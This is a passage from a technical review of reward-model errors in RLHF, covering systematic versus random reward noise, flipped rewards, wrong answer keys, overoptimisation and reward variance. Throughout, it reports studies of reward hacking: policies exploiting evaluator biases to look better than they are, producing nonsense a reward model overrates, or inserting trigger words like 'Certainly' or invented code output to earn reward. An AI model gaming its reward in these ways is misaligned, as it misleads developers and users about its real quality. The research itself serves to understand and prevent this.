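The reward model ranks the two common lengths correctly, but it gives a 76% chance that people will prefer a 500-word answer to a 400-word one, when the true chance is 18%. Because its scores rise with length, reinforcement learning pushes the policy towards the long answers that the reward model misranks. The last column shows the best fit after the two pairs of lengths swap frequencies, so that 400-word and 500-word answers make up 99% of the policy's output. The best $w$ is then −1.16, which ranks the long answers correctly and the short ones incorrectly.

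A reward model with a second parameter, for the square of the length, could represent the true scores exactly, and it would learn them from unlimited data from either policy. With limited data it could still go wrong, since only one pair in 20,000 from the starting policy compares a 400-word answer with a 500-word one. Ackermann and colleagues sampled 278,496 pairs of responses for their language-model experiments. In a dataset of that size, a kind of response with a probability of one in a million would appear 0.6 times on average, so the reward model would have to extrapolate from other responses.

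### Unfamiliar responses and misjudged responses

Suppose the preference data contain many answers like the long, faulty Python function, and the labellers often preferred them without running the code. The faulty function is then well within the training distribution, and the reward model overrates it because it learned from those labels. More comparisons by the same labellers would only reinforce the mistake.

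*The Policy Cliff* (2025) discusses a 2024 study of this problem, known in the study as "unintended sophistry". RLHF made the model's performance look better to people than it was. The policy had learned to exploit human evaluators' biases, which the reward model had picked up from their labels. Reinforcement learning can make answers that exploit these biases more common, but the error was already in the preference data.

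Conversely, a reward model can badly overrate nonsensical text, which an ordinary policy almost never writes. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to find responses that one reward model scored highly and another scored poorly. The policy succeeded more than 80% of the time against three leading reward models, which gave high scores to odd and plainly low-quality text.

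Ordinary reinforcement learning rarely led to such responses. In one experiment with a gold reward model, researchers trained a normal policy for three times the number of steps that gave the best results. They then looked for responses that the reward model scored above average but the gold model placed near the bottom of the starting policy's range. The overtrained policy produced one for 1.3% of the test prompts, while the adversarial policy produced one for every prompt. If a policy writes a particular nonsense response once in a billion attempts, a run with 6,400 scored responses has less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of including it. A mistakenly high score affects the update only if the policy samples the response. The score would then make that response more likely next time.

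A response can also be unfamiliar because it is better than anything in the data. In the toy example, the starting policy never writes 300-word answers, yet the reward model correctly scores them above 200-word ones. Its rule that longer is better holds up to 300 words, but it also makes the model wrongly rank 400-word answers above 300-word ones. Leike and colleagues compare good but surprising solutions to a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, that no human would have recommended but that turned the game in its favour. They want reward models to be accurate on behaviour that a policy has never tried, both to encourage good discoveries and to discourage bad ones. Penalising everything unfamiliar would discourage the good discoveries as well.

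A reward model can score an out-of-distribution response correctly and can misjudge one that resembles its training data. Errors are more likely far from the training data, where the model has less evidence, but their direction and size depend on how it generalises.

### Accuracy as the policy changes

The best-known early demonstration used Atari games, where the game's own score shows how well a policy is playing. Leike and colleagues reproduce an experiment from another 2018 study in which researchers froze a fully trained reward model and used it to train a new policy from scratch. The reward model's score rose over time while the game score collapsed. The reward model had learned while people were still giving feedback on an earlier policy's play, so they could correct loopholes as that policy found them, but nobody corrected the ones the new policy found. The experiment shows that the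 average reward became misleading, but not how often the reward model ranked two attempts wrongly.

Ackermann and colleagues measured ranking accuracy in a small simulation. Their policy chose points on a plane instead of writing text, and the reward model was a network with only four hidden units. At regular points in training, they checked how often the reward model correctly ranked pairs of the policy's current choices. Accuracy was high at first but fell quickly as the policy moved away from its starting distribution. The true reward rose for a while and then fell. The unlimited-data argument predicts this result, but such a small reward model could hardly have represented the true reward, which had many peaks and valleys. For their language models, they report win rates and gold scores rather than the reward model's accuracy on successive policies.

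A more recent experiment with language models found no such decline. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes a judge model that gives each answer a reward equal to its estimated probability of being correct. The policy was Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model. It sampled 25,600 answers during a run, and an answer key showed which of them were correct. Throughout the 100 training steps, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy. The policy's answers grew longer, but their length didn't raise the reward.

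The judge's probabilities also remained fairly accurate. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between the stated probability and the actual share of correct answers, was 0.074 on the policy's answers. A comparison judge built on the same model had an error of 0.141. Neither judge was calibrated on the policy's answers.

So reward models don't inevitably get worse as the policy changes. But the result covers only 100 steps on questions with definite answers, and it concerns correctness, not human preference. A steady average can also hide errors that cancel out. If a judge overrates half of the wrong answers and underrates an equal number of right ones by the same amount, the average gap stays the same but the ranking gets worse.

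### Detecting out-of-distribution responses

Checking every response by hand takes too long, so researchers look for automatic signs that a response is unlike the training data. The most direct sign is a low probability under the policy that wrote the data, $\pi_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)$. But this probability shrinks with every token, so long responses can look unusual just because they are long. If each token has a probability of 0.8, a 100-token response has a probability of about 2 in 10 billion, and a 200-token response is billions of times less likely. Researchers can instead average the log-probability over the tokens, or compare the response's probability under the current policy with its probability under the starting policy. The KL penalty and the importance-weighted retraining proposed by Ackermann and colleagues both use the second comparison.

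A likelihood check doesn't catch the faulty Python function, because the starting policy writes it often. It can also flag responses wrongly, since unusual wording lowers a response's probability without making the response worse. The check also requires a known policy. Ackermann and colleagues point out that their method needs the starting policy's probability for every response in the preference data. Nobody can compute that probability for answers that thousands of Stack Exchange users wrote.

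A different approach uses the reward model's internal features, the numbers it computes from a response before turning them into a score. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, measure how far a response's features $s$ lie from those of the starting policy's responses:

$$D_M(s) = \sqrt{(s - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (s - \mu)}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of the starting policy's features, and the matrix $\Sigma$ describes how they vary. This quantity, the Mahalanobis distance, accounts for the usual variation. A deviation of 0.5 is large for a feature that normally varies by 0.1, but unremarkable for one that normally varies by 2. The researchers flag a response if a distance at least as large as its own would have a probability below 1% under a normal distribution with this average and variation.

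In tests with four language models on 15 datasets, responses that GPT-4 identified as exploiting the reward model had much larger distances than other responses. But this pattern appeared only in a reward model specially trained to discard information irrelevant to preferences, not in a standard one. GPT-4 checked for common forms of exploitation, so the tests provide less evidence about subtle errors.

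Another limitation is that Miao and colleagues measure distance from the starting policy's responses, not from the reward model's training data. In their main experiments, the starting policy was trained on ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, and the reward model on Anthropic's preference data. A response can therefore be typical of the starting policy but unlike anything in the reward model's training data. Feature distance may also miss the faulty Python function. If the reward model hasn't learned to distinguish correct code from code with a missing step, the correct and faulty functions can have nearly the same features.

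Researchers can also train several reward models, with different random seeds or different parts of the data, and measure how much their scores for a response differ. The scores should be similar where the data leave little doubt, but may diverge where the models have to extrapolate. Because the zero point of the scores is arbitrary and can differ between models and prompts, comparing score gaps between responses to the same prompt is safer than comparing raw scores.

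Disagreement among reward models doesn't always increase with a response's feature distance from their training data. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained three policies that differed in how closely they had to stay to a reference policy. The most tightly constrained policy wrote responses whose features were closest to the reward models' training data, but the average disagreement among three reward models was highest for that policy, at 2.09, and lowest for the least constrained one, at 1.80. With only three policies, a perfect ordering like this would occur by chance one time in six, so the result is weak evidence, though it does show that the two measures can give conflicting results.

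Disagreement between reward models is more useful for detecting unusual responses than for detecting familiar mistakes. Bukharin and colleagues trained two reward models on the same preference data with different random seeds and compared their disagreement with the scores of a gold reward model. On the starting policy's responses, the correlation was −0.05, so disagreement barely predicted quality. On the adversarial policy's responses it was −0.70, although that policy had been trained to find responses on which the two models disagreed. They concluded that penalising disagreement throughout training might mostly add noise. Reward models trained on the same labels can also share the same mistakes. They may then all overrate the same faulty response, and their agreement will make the score look reliable.

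## Random noise and systematic error in rewards

Some of a reward model's errors cancel out over many responses. But an error that depends on a feature of the response, such as its length, adds up over training and teaches the policy to produce that feature. Researchers, including Lu and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues, often call a reward model's errors noise, which suggests that they cancel out.

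### Two kinds of error in the policy gradient

A score can be written as the true reward $r^*$ plus two errors:

$$r_\theta(x, y) = r^*(x, y) + b(x, y) + \varepsilon.$$

Here $b(x, y)$ is *systematic error*, the average amount by which the reward model overrates response $y$. *Random noise*, $\varepsilon$, averages zero and is independent of the response. Without the KL penalty, the expected policy gradient on a prompt is

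$$\mathbb{E}\big[r_\theta \nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi\big] = \nabla_\phi \mathbb{E}[r^*] + \nabla_\phi \mathbb{E}[b] + \mathbb{E}[\varepsilon]\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi\big].$$

The last term is zero, so random noise makes single updates more erratic but leaves their average direction unchanged. This is true even if the noise has a nonzero average, because the probabilities of all responses add up to 1, which makes $\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi]$ zero. The middle term generally isn't zero. Training raises the average of $r^* + b$, so overrating a response by some amount $b$ has the same effect as increasing its true reward $r^*$ by that amount.

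Many of the policy's habits affect its responses to every prompt. Suppose one parameter controls how strongly the policy favours a feature $f(y)$, with $f = 1$ for long answers and $f = 0$ for short ones. If the log-odds of a long answer rise in step with this parameter, the expected gradient for it is

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\operatorname{Cov}(r^*, f)\big] + \mathbb{E}_x\big[\operatorname{Cov}(b, f)\big],$$

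where the covariances are taken over the policy's responses to each prompt. The second term is large only if the reward model's errors go with length in the same direction on most prompts.

Strictly speaking, a frozen reward model has no $\varepsilon$, because it repeats its error whenever the policy writes the same response. Sampling that response again therefore doesn't average out the error. Errors can average out only if they differ across prompts. Suppose the model misjudges long answers by 1 point on each of 1,000 prompts, too high or too low as if by coin toss. The average error will typically be about 0.03 points. An error of 0.1 points that always favours long answers would have about three times the effect on the policy's general preference for length. The 1-point errors still matter on individual prompts, because a policy that trains on a prompt often enough can learn the wrong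 answer to it.

### What random flips do to a right-or-wrong reward

Most experiments on reward noise use tasks in which a program checks the answer. A correct response has a true reward of 1 and a wrong one has 0. If each reward flips with probability $p$, a correct response receives $1 - p$ on average and a wrong one receives $p$:

$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid r^*] = p + (1 - 2p)\,r^*.$$

The constant $p$ has no effect on the expected gradient, so flipping multiplies that gradient by $1 - 2p$. With 40% flips, the expected gradient shrinks to a fifth of its size but keeps its direction. At 50% it is zero, and above 50% it reverses. It shrinks because flips lower the average reward of correct responses and raise that of wrong ones, so they are not quite noise in the strict sense above.

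Suppose half of a policy's responses are correct and each reward has a 40% chance of being flipped. Each response then has a 60% chance of pushing the policy in the right direction. After 100 independent responses, there is about a 97% chance that most pushes were in the right direction.

If the two kinds of mistake have different rates, the factor is

$$Y = 1 - \text{false-positive rate} - \text{false-negative rate},$$

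known as Youden's index. A false positive rewards a wrong response, and a false negative rejects a correct one. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this means for GRPO, which also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. The gap between the average advantages of correct and wrong responses becomes $Y/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noisy rewards. If half the responses are correct, 40% flips reduce the gap from 2 to 0.4, again a fifth. If only 10% are correct, the gap falls from 3.3 to 0.4, or about an eighth, because the flips also make the rewards more spread out. Noise therefore costs more on hard prompts.

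Rad and colleagues then derived how the share of wrong responses, $u$, changes during training at learning rate $\eta$:

$$\frac{du}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{Y}{\sigma(u)}\,u^2(1-u)^2.$$

If $Y$ is positive, $u$ eventually falls to zero. If $Y$ is zero, $u$ stays the same on average, and if $Y$ is negative, wrong responses take over. On this account, noise changes how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up, unless the noise is bad enough to make $Y$ zero or negative. The delay can still be long. Late in training with clean rewards, $u$ shrinks in proportion to $1/t^2$, so halving it takes about 1.4 times as many total steps. With false negatives, $u$ shrinks in proportion to $1/t$, so halving it takes twice as many.

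The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-3B, an open language model, to write Python code, and accuracy rose or fell according to the sign of $Y$, as predicted. But training runs end long before $u$ reaches zero, and false negatives and false positives weren't equally harmful even at the same value of $Y$. With $Y$ at 0.3, accuracy was 16.0% when most mistakes were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives, compared with 20.8% for clean rewards.

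### A reward model that overrates long answers

Suppose a policy is equally likely to write any of four responses to a coding question. One is short and correct, two are short and wrong, and one is long and wrong. The reward model recognises the correct response but adds 1.5 points to the long one for its length. The table compares this length bias with random flips. Each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average.

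| Response | True reward | True advantage | Average advantage with 40% flips | Reward model's score | Advantage from that score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, correct | 1 | +0.75 | +0.15 | 1.0 | +0.375 |
| Short, wrong | 0 | −0.25 | −0.05 | 0 | −0.625 |
| Short, wrong | 0 | −0.25 | −0.05 | 0 | −0.625 |
| Long, wrong | 0 | −0.25 | −0.05 | 1.5 | +0.875 |

Random flips shrink every average advantage but leave only the correct response with a positive one. The reward model, by contrast, gives the largest advantage to the long, wrong response. In the formula for length, the true reward contributes −0.06, a slight push towards shorter answers, while the reward model's score contributes +0.22. If the reward model makes the same error on thousands of prompts, the policy learns to write long answers. If it instead subtracted 1.5 points for length on half of those prompts, the average push would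 return to −0.06.

A mismatch rate doesn't show this difference. Three pairs in the group contain one correct and one wrong response, and the reward model misranks one of them (33%). Flipping all four rewards together 40% of the time misranks 40% of such pairs. The reward model has the lower mismatch rate, but its mistakes are consistent with one another.

### Experiments with flipped rewards

*The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that training can succeed despite heavy noise. The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 maths problems, using PPO without a KL penalty. A program set the rewards by comparing each final answer with an answer key. For a random share of the questions, the researchers then flipped the rewards of all four sampled responses. The model began at about 5% accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths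 problems. Its accuracy peaked at 75.85% with clean rewards and at 72.02% with rewards flipped on 40% of questions, but training collapsed when they were flipped on 50%.

Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for all responses to a question together because they expected flips of single responses only to slow learning. Gupta and Joshi (2026) report contrary evidence in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards. In one study of code writing, flipping every reward in up to 15% of groups kept the best validation reward within 2 points of the clean run, while flipping the rewards of 10% of individual responses lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. GRPO's arithmetic may explain the difference. If all eight responses in a group are correct, flipping every reward leaves the rewards equal and every advantage at zero. Flipping only one response's reward gives that response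 an advantage of −2.6, although it is as good as the others.

The tolerance also depends on the model and the training setup. In Lv and colleagues' own experiments, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% of questions flipped, although the factor $1 - 2p$ was still 0.4. Gupta and Joshi cite another set of experiments in which random flips reduced performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points. In *VIMPO*, Kang, Feng and colleagues (2026) flipped 25% of rewards while training Qwen3-4B-Base for 200 steps. The flips reduced accuracy under both GRPO and their own algorithm, though less under theirs.

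A large gain under noisy rewards doesn't prove that the policy learned from what remained of the signal. Lv and colleagues also rewarded the model for using any of 40 phrases typical of careful reasoning, such as "we know that", without checking the answer. Accuracy peaked at 70.21% before the responses grew too long to finish. The run with 40% flips did only 1.8 points better, and the clean run 5.6 points better, so most of the rise from 5% didn't depend on rewarding correct answers. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training an OLMo-2 model with rewards set by coin toss. Accuracy rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%, even though the prompts were random tokens accompanied by a maths instruction. Such models already have abilities that almost any training may bring out, so the fairest baseline for a noisy run is one whose rewards carry no information about correctness.

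### Wrong answer keys

Random flips may also be the wrong model of real errors. Zhu and Kang (2026) argue this in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* about rule-based checkers, which give the same answer the same verdict every time. They studied wrong answer keys. If the correct answer is 12 but the key lists 15, the checker rewards 15 and rejects 12, but it still rejects other wrong answers, such as 9. Flipping the rewards for that question would reward both 15 and 9.

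Zhu and Kang first challenged the claim that even entirely wrong labels work well. *Spurious Rewards: Rethinking Training Signals in RLVR* (2025) reports gains of 15 to 20 points or more on MATH-500 from several kinds of uninformative or incorrect reward. Zhu and Kang checked that paper's dataset of supposedly wrong answers, generated by Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and found that many were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and in others the checking program had failed to recognise an equivalent form of the answer. They removed 16.4% of the data, which left 12,769 problems with wrong labels.

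The same model scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 after training on these problems than after training on clean data. Its accuracy was similar to that of a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format. The loss grew with the share of wrong answer keys, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%. When half the keys were wrong, five modified training algorithms, including one designed to correct for noisy rewards, did not consistently improve on GRPO.

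The researchers also tested errors that people had made. They took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and found mistakes in 372 of them. Across five models, accuracy was 5.7% to 12.1% lower after training on the original examples than after training on the corrected ones. This is the most realistic test in the dispute, since nobody designed the errors to be random or harmful.

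Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, trained different models on different subjects after replacing a share of the correct answers with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. With up to 30% of labels corrupted, most results stayed close to those of clean training. Qwen models still improved on maths and science with 70% corrupted. Llama models on those subjects, and Qwen models on graph problems, got worse when 50% or more were corrupted. Llama's training reward on maths was nearly the same however many labels were wrong, which suggests that it was memorising answers. Extra pretraining on mathematical text, followed by fine-tuning on written-out reasoning, let a small Llama model improve even with 70% of labels corrupted.

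These results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Lv and colleagues measured a loss of 3.8 points with 40% of rewards flipped and called the model robust, while Zhu and Kang measured losses of 1.5 to 9.8 points and called the noise destructive. Much of the disagreement is about whether to compare a noisy run with the untrained model or with a clean run.

A wrong key also affects training only if the policy sometimes gives the answer in that key. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) makes this condition central to its analysis. If no response matches the key, every reward is zero and GRPO makes no update. Keys containing the wrong answers the model gives most often are harmful because its responses do match them. But the wrong answer may be 15 on one question and 7/3 on another, so there may be no general habit that earns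 the reward on both. This may be why models can learn despite so many wrong keys.

### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested errors that share a feature. They trained two small models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, on sums with several decimal numbers, and built specific faults into an otherwise perfect checker. Random flips at moderate rates mainly delayed learning, as did systematic false negatives. When the checker rejected every answer written in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic.

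Systematic false positives did more damage. One checker accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", and accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. Another accepted any response containing "python", and accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under the perfect checker. In the "Certainly" run, the model mostly reasoned soundly and added the word. In the "python" run, it wrote code-like text followed by an invented output.

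To explain the difference, the researchers calculated the average true advantage of the responses that contained a trigger. If a trigger was common at the start and responses containing it were worse than average, training tended to collapse. If those responses were better than average, accuracy tended to level off. Rare triggers that appeared in bad responses usually faded away. In the four-response example, long answers make up a quarter of the policy's output and have a true advantage of −0.25, so a bonus for length belongs to the group where training tended to collapse.

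The initial error rate didn't predict the outcome. One faulty checker accepted wrong answers that were close to the correct number, whether above or below it. When the researchers made it accept only those on one side, it made fewer errors at first, but the final accuracy was worse. The remaining errors probably pushed the model consistently towards overestimates or underestimates. Gupta and Joshi also conclude from the studies they review that the structure of an error matters more than its rate.

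### From answer checkers to learned reward models

Nearly all of these experiments used rewards of 0 or 1 from answer checkers. The gradient derivation works for any score, so it also applies to learned reward models, but the factor $1 - 2p$ doesn't apply to them because a learned score can be wrong by any amount and its errors depend on the response. The results for Qwen-2.5-7B don't show that training can tolerate the Stack Exchange mismatch rate of about 40%, even though that rate is close to the highest flip rate at which the model still trained successfully. Lv and colleagues chose the flipped questions at random, while a reward model may misjudge the same kind of answer on every question.

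Lv and colleagues ran one test with learned reward models. They saved three versions of a reward model during its training on HelpSteer3, with accuracies of 85%, 75% and 65% on held-out data, and used each to train Qwen-2.5-7B. GPT-4o then compared the resulting policies' answers to 200 questions. For the policy trained with the 85% model, the win rate exceeded the loss rate by 4 percentage points against the policy trained with the 75% model, and by 25 points against the one trained with the 65% model. The 95% margin of error could be as large as 14 points, so only the second difference is clear. The less accurate models' scores also varied less, which can slow training by itself, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of wrong rankings.

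Learned reward models are probably more vulnerable to systematic error than the flip experiments suggest, because a policy can easily change the length, tone and formatting of its responses to almost every prompt. In Singhal and colleagues' reward model, for example, score is linked to length, although part of this link may be justified if longer answers are better. Language models used as judges have similar weaknesses. In one study covered by Gupta and Joshi, 94% of a policy's outputs became the opening phrase "Thought Process:", because the judge tended to approve it.

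### Overoptimisation

A policy that exploits systematic error for long enough can overoptimise, as the four-response example shows. The table gives the policy that maximises the RLHF objective at different strengths of the KL penalty, when all four responses start with equal probability. The last column uses the average rewards under 40% random flips instead of the reward model's scores.

| KL penalty $\beta$ | Average score from the reward model | Correct responses | Long, wrong responses | Correct responses with 40% flips instead |
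|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.63 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 1 | 1.03 | 30% | 49% | 29% |
| 0.5 | 1.27 | 25% | 68% | 33% |
| 0.2 | 1.46 | 8% | 92% | 48% |

At first, the correct response and the long, wrong one both become more likely as the short, wrong ones become less likely. Once the short ones are rare, the long response mainly displaces the correct one. The average score would rise steadily throughout, so a developer who saw only that score would not notice the change.

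In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this pattern in language models. Human judgements at every stage would have cost too much, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as a substitute, called the gold reward model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller reward models on 90% of these pairs, then optimised policies against these models using PPO and best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest score.

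As optimisation continued, the gold score rose and then fell. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting policy. The gain in gold score closely followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta' d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta' \log d),$$

with separate fitted values of $\alpha$ and $\beta'$ for each method. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets the initial gain and $\beta'$ how quickly overoptimisation erodes it. Under the second formula, the gold score peaks when $\log d = \alpha/\beta' - 1$. If $\alpha$ were 1, reducing $\beta'$ from 0.5 to 0.4 would move the peak from $d = 2.7$ to $d = 4.5$ and raise it from 1.36 to 1.79. Larger reward models did have smaller values of $\beta'$. A KL penalty didn't improve the gold score that a policy reached at a given distance. It acted like stopping early, although the researchers warned that this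 result might depend on their training settings.

Gao and colleagues also considered whether random noise could explain the fall. If a score is the true reward $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, and both are normally distributed, each extra point of score brings an expected true gain of

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X) + \operatorname{Var}(Z)}$$

points. With equal variances, half of every gain is real. The fraction is never negative, so selecting for higher scores makes progress slower but can't make true quality fall. The researchers therefore attributed the fall mainly to out-of-distribution responses. Their example, much like the earlier one-parameter reward model, was a model that continues to reward length after it has stopped helping. The inference isn't airtight, because noise with more extreme values than a normal distribution could break the rule. The gold model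 also stands in for people, so the experiment leaves out any mistakes in the human labels themselves.

A newer study asks how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters to label up to 300,000 pairs, and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on them. They found that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

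$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence the policy may use. Moving the policy further than about $\log M$ brings no more benefit and risks overoptimisation. The returns on data also diminish quickly. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only 40%.

The researchers repeated the experiment with random label noise, which reversed 33.6% of the preferences. The same formula still fitted well, explaining about 95% of the variation in the peak gain. This noise enters before the reward model is trained, so errors in different labels can partly cancel as the model learns from many comparisons. The researchers fitted the curve's height and slope separately for noisy and clean labels, so the good fit doesn't show that the noise was harmless. They selected or reweighted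 responses from a fixed policy instead of training one with reinforcement learning.

Their theory explains why gains level off but not why they reverse. It assumes an ideal reward model that scores each response at its expected true reward given the data. Optimising such a score further can't lower expected quality. The reward models that Gao and colleagues trained had no such guarantee, even though all their training labels agreed with the gold model.

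## Why a more accurate reward model may not train a better policy

A reward model that ranks every response correctly can train a policy more slowly than one that makes mistakes. Developers usually choose between reward models by accuracy, assuming that fewer misjudgements mean a better trained policy, but accuracy doesn't measure whether the errors share a pattern or how far apart the scores are.

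### Accuracy and reward variance

Benchmarks measure a reward model's accuracy, also called *ranking accuracy*, on fixed pairs of responses, which may come from many different models. *On-policy accuracy* is the same measure on pairs that the policy itself wrote. Both depend only on the order of the scores within each pair.

*Reward variance* measures how far apart the scores are. For a policy $\pi$ and a prompt $x$, it is

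$$\operatorname{Var}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r_\theta(x, y)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y, y' \sim \pi}\Big[\big(r_\theta(x, y) - r_\theta(x, y')\big)^2\Big],$$

or half the average squared gap between two responses sampled from the policy. The same reward model can have a high variance for one policy and a low variance for another, because the two policies write different responses.

Suppose a policy is equally likely to write each of four Python functions, which pass three, two, one and none of the same three tests. The table compares three reward models. The first two rank the functions identically, but the gaps between the second model's scores are a tenth as large. The third has wide gaps but swaps the two middle functions.

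| | Tests passed | Wide scores | Narrow scores | Wide scores, one swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function A | 3 | 3.0 | 1.65 | 3.0 |
| Function B | 2 | 2.0 | 1.55 | 1.0 |
| Function C | 1 | 1.0 | 1.45 | 2.0 |
| Function D | 0 | 0.0 | 1.35 | 0.0 |
| Ranking accuracy | | 100% | 100% | 83% |
| Reward variance | | 1.25 | 0.0125 | 1.25 |
| Average tests passed after one update | | 1.81 | 1.53 | 1.75 |

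Before training, the policy's functions pass 1.5 tests on average. Function A's advantage is +1.5 under the wide scores and +0.15 under the narrow ones, so one gradient step of size 1 raises its probability from 25% to 35% with the wide scores and to 26% with the narrow ones. The reward model with wide scores swaps one pair and so gets one comparison in six wrong, but in one step it improves the policy far more than the model with narrow scores, which gets every comparison right.

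Without a KL penalty, the narrow scores would lead to the same policy after about ten times as many steps. Adding a penalty makes them lead to a worse policy, because it outweighs the small gaps between the scores. If $\beta$ is 0.5, the policy that maximises the RLHF objective passes an average of 2.84 tests under the wide scores, 2.74 under the swapped ones and 1.75 under the narrow ones.

### Whether GRPO removes the problem

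GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's scores. A group containing all four functions therefore has advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34 under both the wide and the narrow scores, and the two reward models train the policy identically. So the disadvantage of narrow scores depends on the training algorithm.

The rescaling also enlarges errors. Suppose each score is off by an independent amount that varies from prompt to prompt, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The wide scores would almost never put two neighbouring functions in the wrong order, but the narrow ones would do so 36% of the time, and GRPO would turn those mistakes into full-sized updates. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) gives an extreme case in which seven of eight responses have the same score and the eighth scores slightly higher. The eighth's advantage is then about 2.5, however small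 the difference. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a minimum error for GRPO's gradient estimate that is inversely proportional to reward variance if the noise stays the same.

Experiments in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) suggest that this matters for learned reward models. Leaving out the division improved both the quality and the diversity of the policy's responses with a Bradley-Terry reward model, but made little difference when the rewards were sparse and noise-free. A compromise is to divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which corrects the overall scale but keeps updates small for prompts with small reward gaps.

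### Theory and experiments on reward variance

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* contains the main theoretical result on reward variance. If a reward model barely separates the responses a policy is likely to write, neither the reward model's score nor the true reward can rise quickly. The time needed to raise either by a given amount is at least proportional to

$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_x\big[\operatorname{Var}_{y \sim \pi}[r_\theta(x, y)]\big]\Big)^{-1/3},$$

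where $\pi$ is the starting policy. Dividing the variance by 1,000 therefore makes this minimum ten times as long. The proof first uses the fact that the gradient shrinks with the variance. It then shows that the gradient can't grow quickly either, so the policy remains stuck for a while.

A second theorem covers policies with a separate adjustable number for each response, like the one in the example. For any such starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that takes arbitrarily long to improve it and an almost completely inaccurate one that improves it quickly. The inaccurate model gives one excellent response a much higher score than everything else and ranks the rest badly. At almost any level of accuracy, some reward models train the policy quickly and others slowly, so the theorem doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful. The theorems assume exact gradients and tiny steps,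 and they don't cover GRPO's rescaling.

To test the theory, the researchers trained the fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B policy with seven sources of reward. Five were reward models trained on different mixtures of UltraFeedback pairs and pairs written by the policy. The sixth was the gold model, ArmoRM. The seventh was a copy of ArmoRM with its scores divided by 1,000 on half the prompts. This division left every ranking intact but almost removed the signal on those prompts. The researchers put all seven on a common overall scale before training.

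| Source of reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on UltraFeedback pairs | On-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of training pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 63.0% | 66.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 73.2% | 65.6% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 75.8% | 64.0% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 75.4% | 61.6% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 76.2% | 58.7% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM, reduced on half the prompts | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

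The algorithm was RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), which compares each response's score with the average score of the other responses to the same prompt. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) proves that this is GRPO without the division by the standard deviation, up to a constant factor. The reduced copy of ArmoRM raised the true reward, as measured by the original ArmoRM, much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For about the first two epochs, some learned reward models did better than the original ArmoRM, but their advantage disappeared with longer training, as the true reward levelled off and sometimes fell. The accurate models also reached a given true reward with a smaller KL divergence from the starting policy.

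Progress was slow under the reduced copy, but this may not carry over to GRPO. The researchers sampled two responses per prompt. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that, for a group of two, GRPO's division by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the score difference. Dividing both scores by 1,000 would then have almost no effect. The researchers ran GRPO only with publicly available reward models, not with the reduced copy.

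The evidence for variance as a general predictor is also weaker than the main experiment suggests. After one epoch, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward, while on-policy accuracy had a correlation of −0.28. But the comparison included the artificial model with perfect accuracy and low variance, which was bound to lower the correlation for accuracy. Among the five trained reward models, variance and on-policy accuracy rose together, so their results can't show which of the two helped. In three versions of the experiment with a smaller policy, the correlation for variance was between 0.26 and 0.41. An average of variance and accuracy usually predicted the gain better than either alone.

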